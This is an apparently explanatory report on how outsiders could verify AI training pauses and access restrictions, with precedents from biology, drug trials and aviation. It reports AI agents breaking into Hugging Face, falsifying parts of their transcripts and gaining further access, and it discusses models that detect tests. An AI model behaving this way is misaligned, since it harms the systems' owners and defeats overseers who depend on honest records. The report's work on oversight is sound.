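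## Checking from outside that a pause or restriction is real

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers could tell that the model was no longer available. They would not notice a pause in training, which takes place in data centres they never see. Outsiders knew about OpenAI's training pauses only because the company announced them.

A regulator, a rival or a member of the public who wants more than an announcement has to confirm four claims.

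| Claim | Evidence that would support it | How a company could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The named work stopped | Job records, power use, dates of saved versions of the model | Rename the run, or stop only part of it |
| It did not continue elsewhere | A full count of the company's chips, including rented ones | Use machines that nobody declared |
| Access is as limited as the company says | Account lists, login records, staff interviews | Leave out contractors or spare copies of the weights |
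| The condition for resuming was met | Test results and the safety case | Choose easy tests, or reinterpret the condition |

An outsider can check the last claim only if the company has stated its condition clearly. An inspector could have looked into OpenAI's two conditions for restarting in October, but its condition for the largest planned RL run was too vague to check.

An inspector can repeat the developer's tests or examine how the developer carried them out. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, calls the second approach a confirmatory assessment, in which the inspector checks whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusions. A confirmatory assessment is cheaper than independent testing, but it may miss a danger that the developer's tests were not designed to find.

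### The outside assessment of the Hugging Face break-in

METR investigated the break-in with help from Redwood Research. The investigation shows how much outsiders can learn on a developer's premises and how much the developer controls what they see. Platformer, a technology newsletter, pointed out that OpenAI was not required to let the investigators in.

OpenAI planned for the investigators to spend two days on site at the end of July, but invited them back twice in August after they found gaps in their data. They began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the last visit they had nearly 1,200 more from a broader search, with some overlap. They revised their report substantially after the return visits, so a two-day inspection would have produced a much poorer account.

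OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they could examine the period from 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed came from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs.

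For checking a pause, these exclusions matter more than the short visits. According to METR, OpenAI paused some evaluations after an outage in early July and approved a restart on 7 July. The evaluations it then launched led to the break-in. An outside check of a pause should establish whether the company had enough evidence to restart, but that was not one of the seven questions. METR also had to rely on OpenAI's statement that the prototype was locked away, because nobody had asked the investigators to inspect that restriction.

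METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 at normal prices. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in, to analyse the transcripts, and could not rule out that the model had misled it. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report and limited verbatim quotations from the models' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report to the company. The published version includes a statement that, except where noted, the removals did not affect anything important to its conclusions.

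The investigators also acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their decisions while drafting and editing a harsh report, though they stood by their conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this, because the inspector would not need an invitation.

OpenAI separately hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Their review may have caught mistakes, but a company chooses its own advisers and decides what to ask them.

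### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish their findings. Ten days later OpenAI announced that outside groups could assess models during training and evaluation as well as before release. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that this announcement named no partner and set no terms of access. According to 杨 in the Chinese news report *OpenAI新举措*, Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said that training and evaluation mattered as much as deployment now that the risks were rising.

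On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table shows their plans and the terms they have disclosed.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
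| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment |

None of these assessments is meant to confirm that a pause took place. METR's comes closest, because it includes saved versions of the model, records of its training tasks and monitoring records from one run. Those could help establish when the model changed and what OpenAI knew at the time. The run may be the one OpenAI put on hold in August, although the description quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) does not connect the two.

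Some of the pilot's terms would make it hard to report a broken pause publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Both the research prototype and the long-task model were internal when OpenAI restricted them, so the rule would cover a similar case in future. Transluce will give its full, uncensored findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That gives the board evidence that doesn't come from management, but the public would still depend on the board to act on it.

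*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo needs this right because it can publish what OpenAI staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it by other means. This would apply, for example, if an engineer told Apollo that a supposedly paused run was still going. If OpenAI refused to confirm something, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, though perhaps not what it was.

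Critics consider the access too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff the company has not already approved. The lack of Slack access would weaken checks on a pause, because people still working on a stopped project have to discuss it somewhere, and messages written at the time are harder to tidy up than answers in a later interview.

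Anthropic is embedding evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm that will receive at least $1 billion from Anthropic over five years and is also one of its large customers. Anthropic wrote that a shared or government fund should provide the money, but that neither existed yet. METR and Transluce avoid this conflict of interest by refusing payment, but they still depend on OpenAI for computing and for permission to be at the company. A shared fund would solve the payment problem but would not remove that dependence.

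OpenAI also wants assessors to wait to publish their findings until developers have had time to fix problems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is reasonable for a security flaw, because an early report could help attackers, but less reasonable for a finding that a company did not stop when it said it had.

### Employees who could report a false pause

Engineers who work on a run know whether it has stopped. A company that secretly kept a large run going would need many of them to stay quiet, so protecting those who speak up makes faking a pause riskier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely on people, including whistleblowers.

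California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so announcing a pause that never happened could be illegal. The best witness might be someone who schedules computing jobs or maintains the data centre, but SB 53's protection may not cover that person, who would then have to rely on more general whistleblower law.

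OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect staff from retaliation for concerns they raise in good faith. Staff can report to government agencies or use an anonymous hotline, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, called the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer had published. At the time, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs.

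OpenAI's September guidelines would also let employees request the original records of a serious misalignment incident and samples of the model's output. Staff outside the responsible team could then check management's account. A false account would be harder to maintain if hundreds of people could see the evidence.

These protections do not clearly cover an employee who talks to an outside evaluator, which was one of the issues when OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they were dismissed over the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside safety organisation, and The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October.

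OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the company gave no further details.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He maintained that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and according to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

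The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company must be able to enforce rules on confidential information, particularly when a leak might help someone steal a model. But outsiders still do not know which rule OpenAI says they broke or what they allegedly shared. This is bad for verification even if the dismissals were justified. METR spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth during its investigation and relied on them to understand how the company had selected its data. Employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably tell it less. OpenAI's November system of pre-approved staff makes the limits clearer, but it also lets the company choose which employees evaluators hear from.

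### Counting chips and measuring power

Physical evidence depends less on anyone's willingness to talk. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which are expensive, come from few manufacturers and use a lot of electricity. An inspector can compare purchase records and serial numbers with the chips in each building, and compare electricity use with the work the company declares.

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips that each draw about 1.4 kilowatts, including a share of the power for servers and cooling. At full load it uses

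100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140,000 kW = 140 MW

A power company's records would clearly show this. The next table assumes that the site normally uses 60,000 chips to serve customers and 40,000 for RL training, and that an idle chip still draws 30% of its full power.

| What happens at the site | Power use |
|---|---|
| Normal work | 140 MW |
| RL training stops, and its chips serve customers instead | 140 MW |
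| RL training stops, and its chips stand idle | About 101 MW |
| All work stops, and every chip stands idle | 42 MW |
| The company switches everything off | Close to zero |

A power reading of 140 MW shows that the site is running, but not whether it is serving customers or doing RL training. A company that paused training and used the chips to serve customers would produce the same reading as one that changed nothing.

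The meter is much better at confirming a complete shutdown than a pause in one kind of work. If a company claimed to have switched off the whole site but secretly kept 5,000 chips running, those chips would draw 7 MW when the site should be drawing almost nothing. At a busy site, the same 7 MW would be 5% of the total, and ordinary changes in demand could easily hide it. Inspectors can verify a shutdown by looking for any activity, but to verify a partial pause they have to tell permitted activity from forbidden activity.

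More detailed power readings could help inspectors detect some kinds of training. Choukse and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, explain that the chips in a large training job calculate at the same time and then exchange their results. Calculating takes far more power than exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls repeatedly, and a fast meter could detect this pattern. But the swings can damage the electricity grid, and the paper describes ways to smooth them out. A company could therefore have good engineering reasons for removing the pattern that inspectors would look for.

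RL training is also harder to recognise than other training, because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which is the same kind of computing as answering customers. Only the updates to its weights are distinctive, and a company can run those on a smaller group of chips. Most of the pauses OpenAI announced in 2026 involved RL training.

Chip counts cover only the machines that inspectors know about, so a developer might avoid them by renting capacity abroad or having a partner run the work. Chipmakers can build chips that reply to a trusted server with a signed message. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay in the reply limits how far the chip can be from the server. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional location software of this kind. The software could show that a chip was not where its owner claimed, but not what the chip was doing.

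### Network limits, signed logs and repeated work

Inspectors could instead restrict how chips communicate. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Kulp, Gonzales, Smith and colleagues at the research organisation RAND describe chips that can exchange data at high speed only with a small, fixed set of other chips. Each set could still answer customers, because text can be sent over a slow connection, but many sets would struggle to train a large model together.

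Sending a complete copy of a model with one trillion one-byte weights over a connection of one gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, or a little over two hours. Conventional training exchanges a comparable amount of data every few seconds or minutes, so limiting connections to that speed would make it impractically slow. RL training can tolerate longer delays, because many copies of the model can attempt tasks with slightly old weights. *INTELLECT-2* (Prime Intellect, 2025) describes RL training of a 32-billion-parameter model on computers scattered around the world. That model was far smaller than a frontier one, but the project shows that a network limit strict enough to prevent conventional training may not prevent RL.

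Signed logs would record the work done on the chips. Each time a job starts, the hardware records the time, the program and a digital fingerprint of the model, then signs the entry with a key that the operator cannot read. Every entry also contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so deleting or changing an entry creates a mismatch that an inspector can detect. The inspector can also add up the declared work and compare it with the site's capacity. A site with 100,000 chips has a capacity of 2.4 million chip-hours a day. If the logged work adds up to only 2.35 million, the missing 50,000 equal about 2,100 chips running around the clock.

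The model, like the company, may have a reason to alter the records. During the Hugging Face incident, models falsified small parts of their transcripts and later gained further access to OpenAI's systems. METR thought it unlikely that the models had changed much of the evidence but could not rule it out. Logs therefore have to be kept where neither the model nor the staff can alter them.

Inspectors also need to know that the logged jobs are the ones that actually ran. They can choose some of these jobs at random, repeat them on a trusted machine and compare the results. If 5% of the logged jobs are false entries that disguise a hidden run, and repeating a false one always exposes it, checking 60 jobs at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

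Comparing the outputs of two runs for an exact match does not work, because tiny rounding differences can lead the same model to produce different text. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter, Rinberg and colleagues (2025) instead give both runs the same random choices and measure how far the outputs differ. From about 300 tokens of output, their method reliably detected that a model had been replaced with a more heavily compressed version. INTELLECT-2's organisers used a related check on work from computers they did not control.

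An inspector who reruns a job can confirm which model produced an answer, but not why the company wanted it. If the company labels its reinforcement learning (RL) practice tasks as customer requests, every rerun will still match. The inspector would also have to check that the answers went to real customers, and compare fingerprints of the model's weights to see whether they changed during the pause. Even then, the company could save the practice attempts and use them to update the model later. Old attempts are less useful for training than new ones, but a pause that allows unlimited inference still lets a company do part of RL training in advance.

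| Method | What it can establish | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Power meters | Whether a large site is running | Ordinary equipment |
| Chip counts | How much work a known site could do | Ordinary records and inspections |
| Signed statements by chips | Which chip is present and what basic software it runs | Available on commercial chips |
| Network limits | That chips cannot easily train a large model together | Proposed by RAND |
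| Repeating declared work | Which model produced an output | Tested on open models and used in INTELLECT-2 |
| Complete signed logs from sealed hardware | What every chip did | Proposed designs |

Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that some of the technology they proposed had yet to be built or tested against determined attackers. An inspector verifying a pause at short notice would have to rely mainly on meters, company records and interviews.

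### Secrecy and security

Developers have good reasons to worry about inspections. Someone who can read training records may learn how to build a competing model, and a visitor might even copy the weights. The records may also contain customers' private information. Each new person or device with access gives thieves another way in, which works against a pause meant to contain a dangerous model.

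Much of the evidence about a pause is less sensitive than this. A list of when jobs started and stopped reveals little about how the training works. The number of chips a run used reveals more, and OpenAI had METR remove some such figures from its report. An inspector could see these figures on site and publish only a conclusion, if it also had the right to report when the company withheld something it needed.

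For more sensitive checks, the repeated jobs can run on a sealed machine inside the developer's building. The developer and the inspector examine the machine beforehand and erase or destroy its memory afterwards. It has no connection to the outside and reports only whether the results match, so the inspector never sees the weights or the customers' requests. This should answer most of the secrecy objection, but both parties have to trust the machine, and a rival government might not accept hardware that the other side could have altered.

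*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025) proposes building inspection into the hardware. A secure processor would sit beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and check that the chip's work followed agreed rules. This could provide far more complete evidence than occasional visits. It would also give great power to whoever can change the rules, since they could use the same processors to switch off a competitor's or another country's computers. Baker and colleagues also call for safeguards against abuse.

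Secure hardware is also hard to protect from its owner. In *TEE.fail* (2025), academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from supposedly protected servers, and then undermined the signed statements of Nvidia's AI chips. The attack required physical access to the server, so it is a modest concern for a customer renting a machine in a guarded data centre but a serious one for an inspector, because the company under inspection owns the building. Inspectors would still need seals, cameras and surprise visits to protect the chips, even though the chips are meant to reduce the need for visits.

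## Earlier pauses in biology, medicine and aviation

Long before AI developers faced the same problem, biologists, drug regulators and aviation authorities had halted dangerous work and decided when to restart it. The table compares four cases. Recombinant DNA is DNA joined from different organisms. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. A clinical hold is an order from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that stops a human drug trial.

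| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Gain-of-function, 2014 | Clinical holds | Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What set it off | A new technique with unknown hazards | Accidents in federal laboratories, after disputed bird flu experiments | Danger or missing information in a proposed or running trial | Two crashes that killed 346 people |
| Who ordered it | Nobody could; scientists asked one another | The US government, as funder | The FDA, by law | Each country's aviation authority, by law |
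| What it covered | Two types of experiment | New federal money for some work on three kinds of virus | One trial, or all trials of a drug | Flights, but not manufacture |
| Condition for ending it | Better knowledge of the hazards, or a way to contain them | A new government policy | Satisfactory answers to the FDA's objections | Approved repairs and pilot training |
| Length | 7 months to the conference, 23 to federal guidelines | 38 months | No fixed length; often several months | 20 months in the US, 33 in China |
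| What followed | Most work resumed under containment rules | A review that saw three proposals in almost five years | The trial resumes, changes or ends | Return to service and a stricter certification law |

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

By 1974 biologists could insert foreign DNA into bacteria, which then copied it. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One type could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that replicates by itself.

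The eleven signatories had no power to enforce the moratorium, and they acknowledged that they were acting on potential risks with little experimental data. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. No inspectors checked the laboratories, but compliance is plausible because few groups could do the work and some of the leading ones had signed the letter.

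The letter asked for a delay until scientists had evaluated the hazards better "or until adequate methods are developed" for preventing the spread of the new DNA. When about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they still knew little about whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside, and even less about whether the added DNA would help them survive. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* relied on the second condition and concluded that most of the work should go ahead anyway, behind barriers that matched the estimated risk.

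The lowest of four levels of containment required little more than laboratory coats, a ban on eating and prompt disinfection. The highest required air locks, showers and treatment of all waste. For riskier work, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly multiply outside the laboratory. The participants continued to defer a few experiments they thought no available barrier could contain, including work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes and with toxin genes.

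OpenAI's decision to restart training in October 2026 also rested on stronger barriers, but the biologists could test one of theirs far more thoroughly. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued its guidelines in June 1976. For one class of weakened bacteria, they allowed no more than one cell in 100 million to keep the foreign DNA going outside special laboratory conditions. By the rule of three, testers would need to find no survivors among about 300 million cells to be 95% confident that the bacteria met that limit. Less than a millilitre of dense culture contains that many cells. For the same assurance about break-ins, an AI developer would need 300 million runs of realistic tasks without one, and an AI model, unlike the bacteria, might recognise that it was being tested.

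The guidelines turned a voluntary agreement into a condition of funding. They still apply only to institutions that NIH supports, according to NIH's comparison of the old and proposed rules (2026), so a company using its own money and laboratories could ignore them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a replacement that would cover other biological hazards too, but would still leave out organisations that take no NIH money.

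### The pause on gain-of-function research

In 2012 two teams published experiments that had made a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. Two years later, staff at one federal laboratory mistakenly sent live anthrax bacteria to another, and researchers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a government cold room, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the US Congress's auditors.

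On 17 October 2014, the U.S. government paused new funding for research that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them, by the respiratory route (U.S. Government, 2014). The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was urgently needed for public health or national security.

The pause did not stop all the work it described. In an FAQ the next month, the U.S. Government (2014) explained that it had stopped affected research under contracts but that the pause was voluntary for research under existing grants. NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall within the pause, and GAO later gave the number as 21. In May 2016, 19 months after the pause began, NIAID (2016), the NIH institute for infectious diseases, told one grant holder by letter that, based on its latest progress report, its coronavirus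 research might be covered. The letter suggests that the funder relied heavily on researchers' own accounts of their work, though it doesn't establish that anyone broke the rules.

Francis Collins, then director of NIH, acknowledged that the agency had continued to assess and fund some gain-of-function experiments during the moratorium, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. This did not necessarily violate the moratorium, which covered only some experiments and allowed exceptions.

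The government also meant the pause to be much shorter. It expected its advisers to take six months and drafting a policy to take three. The advisers finished in May 2016, after 19 months, and the policy took another 19. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on 19 December 2017.

The written condition did little to prevent this delay. The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy, and a laboratory could not speed that up with better barriers or better evidence. The condition also did not require anyone to find that a particular experiment was safe. OpenAI's rule for Critical models has a similar weakness, because it also depends on a document that nobody had written. But OpenAI writes its own standard, so it could finish the document too quickly as easily as too slowly.

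### The review that replaced the funding pause

Under the 2017 policy, a funding agency had to refer the riskiest proposals to a group of experts from across the health department. *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, lists some of the group's eight criteria. The benefits had to justify the risks, the laboratory had to be able to work safely, and there had to be no safer way to answer the question equally well.

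Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, pointed out a flaw in the last of these. If scientists ask whether one particular strain can evolve to spread between ferrets, they can find out for certain only by doing the dangerous experiment, so the proposal always passes. He doubted the answer would be very useful, because every natural strain is different. AI developers could exploit a similar rule by defining a research question so narrowly that they could answer it only by using their most dangerous model.

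The group's recommendations did not bind the funding agency, and the group had reviewed only three proposals by September 2022. Two were projects from 2013 that the pause had interrupted, and the group approved both in 2018. NIH funded the third after the researchers switched to a method that avoided creating a more dangerous virus. GAO found that the department had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant in the rule for referring proposals, so the department could not be sure it was receiving every proposal that should be referred. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that, by December 2025, the department had still not acted on the recommendation to explain the term.

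By then President Trump had ordered another suspension of funding, in May 2025, and NIH had applied it the next month. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) went further on 20 July 2026, banning federal money for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. An independent body has to review borderline proposals before an agency can fund them. Researchers who find that funded work may have become dangerous must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

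CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November. It also reports that the American Society for Microbiology thinks the policy's broad definitions will hinder work against infectious diseases and would rather see investment in safer laboratories.

According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law, because the policy reaches private money only indirectly. That limit makes it a poor model for pausing AI, since federal grants pay for a large share of virus research, while the leading AI developers raise money from investors and customers.

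### The FDA's clinical hold

A company or university that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first send the FDA an application with its laboratory results, manufacturing details and trial plan. The trial can begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the FDA orders a hold. The agency can also suspend a trial already under way.

Under federal regulations, the FDA can stop an early trial if participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the researchers are not qualified, if the document that informs researchers about the drug is misleading or seriously incomplete, or if the application contains too little information to judge the risk. In later trials, it can also object to a design that clearly cannot answer the trial's question.

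The FDA's power to pause a trial because information is missing is especially relevant to AI. The FDA does not have to prove that the drug is dangerous, because the sponsor (the organisation responsible for the trial) has to provide enough evidence to assess it. OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases place a similar burden on the training team, but the reviewers are the team's own colleagues.

Unless participants are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA normally tries to resolve a problem with the sponsor before ordering a hold. If it orders one, it has to explain why in writing within 30 days. The sponsor then answers each objection, and the agency has 30 days to respond to a complete answer. If it misses that deadline, the trial stays on hold, whereas a new trial can start if the agency doesn't respond. This difference is sensible once somebody has found a specific problem.

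Holds are fairly common. In *Investigational New Drug applications* (2016), Lapteva and Pariser of the FDA counted 125 holds among the 1,410 new applications the agency's drug centre received in 2013, or about 9%. That figure excludes trials the FDA stopped after they had started.

Their length varies with the question the sponsor has to answer:

| Trial | Reason for the halt | Time until the FDA allowed it to go ahead |
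|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine, 2020 | A British participant's unexplained neurological illness | About 7 weeks |
| Bluebird bio's gene therapy for sickle cell disease, 2021 | Leukaemia in a participant | About 15 weeks |
| CRISPR Therapeutics and Vertex's gene-editing treatment, 2018 | Questions about the application before the first US trial | About 19 weeks |

These well-known holds all ended with permission to continue, so they are not a fair sample. If a hold lasts a year or more, the FDA can declare the application inactive, and some sponsors give up.

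British regulators let AstraZeneca resume its trial after only six days. They and the FDA were considering the same patient, so the difference in timing came from how much evidence each regulator wanted and how soon it received it. In Bluebird's case, investigators examined the patient's cancer cells and concluded that the virus used to deliver the therapy was very unlikely to have caused the disease. They could settle this narrow question about cause with physical evidence. Anthropic replayed its 2026 incidents for a similar purpose but could not identify a single root cause.

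The clinical hold is still the most useful of the four precedents for AI, because it is a routine procedure with an established process for lifting it. The government's 30-day vetting of AI models is voluntary and, unlike a clinical hold, doesn't require the government to list what a developer must fix. An AI version would also need to start before public release, because a developer can use a new model inside the company, whereas a drug company cannot give an untested drug to its own employees without an application.

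Drug trials also have an advantage that would be difficult to copy for AI. The drug under review normally stays the same, and a sponsor that changes it has to tell the FDA. A model in RL training keeps changing, so an answer given to a regulator last month might no longer apply.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. In that crash and a later one in Ethiopia, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS, a flight control program that relied on that one sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

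After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA estimated that, without a repair, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The second crash, on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people. The FAA had the legal power to ground the MAX between the two crashes but was not yet willing to act on incomplete evidence.

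Other regulators grounded the aircraft before the FAA, which said on 12 March that it had no basis for doing so. The FAA ordered a grounding the next day, citing evidence from the crash site and satellite data that linked the two accidents.

| Authority | Grounded | Allowed to return | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 | 33 months |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | 23 months |
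| Australia | 12 March 2019 | 26 February 2021 | 24 months |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | 20 January 2021 | 22 months |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | 20 months |

The FAA's order allowing the MAX to fly again required airlines to install software that compared two sensors, activated MCAS only once each time the nose rose too high, and never pushed the nose down harder than a pilot could counteract. Airlines also had to separate some wiring, test the sensors, and fly each aircraft without passengers before using it again. Pilots needed new training, including time in a simulator.

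Boeing had hoped to return the aircraft to service much sooner, but in June 2019 FAA pilots found another problem in a simulator, involving a failure in a flight control computer. Boeing then redesigned the software so that the aircraft's two computers would check each other. Returning the aircraft to service after the first proposed repair would have left this fault in place, which is a good argument for checking a halted system for problems beyond those that caused the incident.

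A team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reviewed how the FAA had originally certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and found that the agency had not fully understood MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The FAA's right to see evidence was therefore not enough, because it relied on Boeing to point out what mattered.

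In December 2020 Congress strengthened the rules for certifying aircraft and for disclosing safety-critical information. The FAA also acted faster in its next MAX emergency. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft on 5 January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day, and within three weeks it had approved the inspections they needed before flying again. The panel blew out because bolts were missing, a fault unrelated to MCAS, so the careful repair of that one system had not made the rest of the aircraft safe.

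### Which halts held and which drifted

The clinical holds and the MAX grounding were hard to evade because they were legally binding. The biologists' 1974 moratorium was voluntary, but they kept to it. It was short, covered a few experiments and came before anyone had a product to sell. AI developers are also few, which should make an agreement easier, but they already have investors, customers and rivals, so a voluntary pause would probably come under pressure much sooner than the biologists' did.

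A clear scope mattered nearly as much. Anyone could tell whether an aircraft was a 737 MAX and whether it was flying, but deciding whether an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to make a virus more dangerous took expert judgement, often before anyone knew the result. A pause on all models above a set level of ability would fall between the two, because a developer has to test a model to find out whether the pause covers it.

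A long pause can still make progress toward ending. The Boeing 737 MAX stayed grounded for 20 months partly because testers kept finding problems, and Boeing could shorten the wait by fixing them. The gain-of-function pause lasted almost twice as long while scientists waited for officials to write a policy. Developers and regulators would do better to copy the clinical hold, in which the regulator gives the sponsor a list of objections to answer and must reply to those answers by a deadline.

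Other aviation authorities provided a useful check on the FAA by making their own decisions about the MAX, both when the FAA hesitated to ground the plane and when it was the first to let it return. Separate decisions like these would give weaker protection against a dangerous AI model. Europe could keep the MAX out of its airspace whatever the FAA decided, but a model running on American computers could attack a European company over the internet even if Europe banned it.

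### Faults that appear only outside a test

Engineers could feed the old MCAS software a false sensor reading in a simulator, watch it push the nose down, and then confirm that the new software did not do so when given the same reading. The aircraft behaved the same way whether or not an inspector was on board. With an AI model, investigators measure how often a behaviour occurs instead of getting a single answer, as Anthropic did in its replays, and a low rate may mean only that the model has detected the test.

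Machines have been built to pass inspections in this way before. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to detect the laboratory emissions test and run their pollution controls fully only during it. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Once regulators knew what to look for, they could trace the behaviour to instructions people had written, whereas training leaves no such instructions in a model's weights.

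The researchers could safely let a car pollute for a few more hours to collect their data, but a developer that measured a suspect model's behaviour in ordinary use would risk another break-in.

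## What pauses and restrictions cost and achieve

OpenAI has quantified only one drawback of its safety measures in 2026, the computing power used for monitoring. In August it estimated that its expanded monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power of the inference it covers, although the share varies a lot between kinds of training and testing. A spokesperson described this as a cost of internal research, according to The Next Web.

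Suppose a company runs its models on 40,000 chips, and monitoring them takes the equivalent of another 8,000. If the company can't get more chips, it has to divide the ones it has, with about 33,300 for the models and 6,700 for the monitors. The models then do a sixth less work per week, so a project that would have taken ten weeks takes twelve.

OpenAI's two halts in training, in the summer and in September, lasted about 25 days in total. If computing power is what limits research, a year of monitoring loses a sixth of the year's work, or about 61 days, which is more than twice as much as both halts. The comparison is rough, because the two halts covered different work and some of the idle chips could do something else. Still, a developer afraid of falling behind probably has more to fear from permanent safeguards than from a short pause.

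There are no public figures for the other costs. OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". When it withdrew its long-task model, staff lost a tool they liked. The newsletter thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it was a good sign that the company had accepted slower internal progress to allow more testing.

Anthropic faced some of the same disruption, although it had said in August that it did not need to slow down. 杨 reports that after its own incidents the company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze the configuration of some RL training environments and paused non-essential training.

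### What users lost

The training pauses did not affect the public directly. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers ran as usual in September. Restrictions on access affected users more. Customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June, and most people waited 13 days longer for GPT-5.6 than the first approved customers did.

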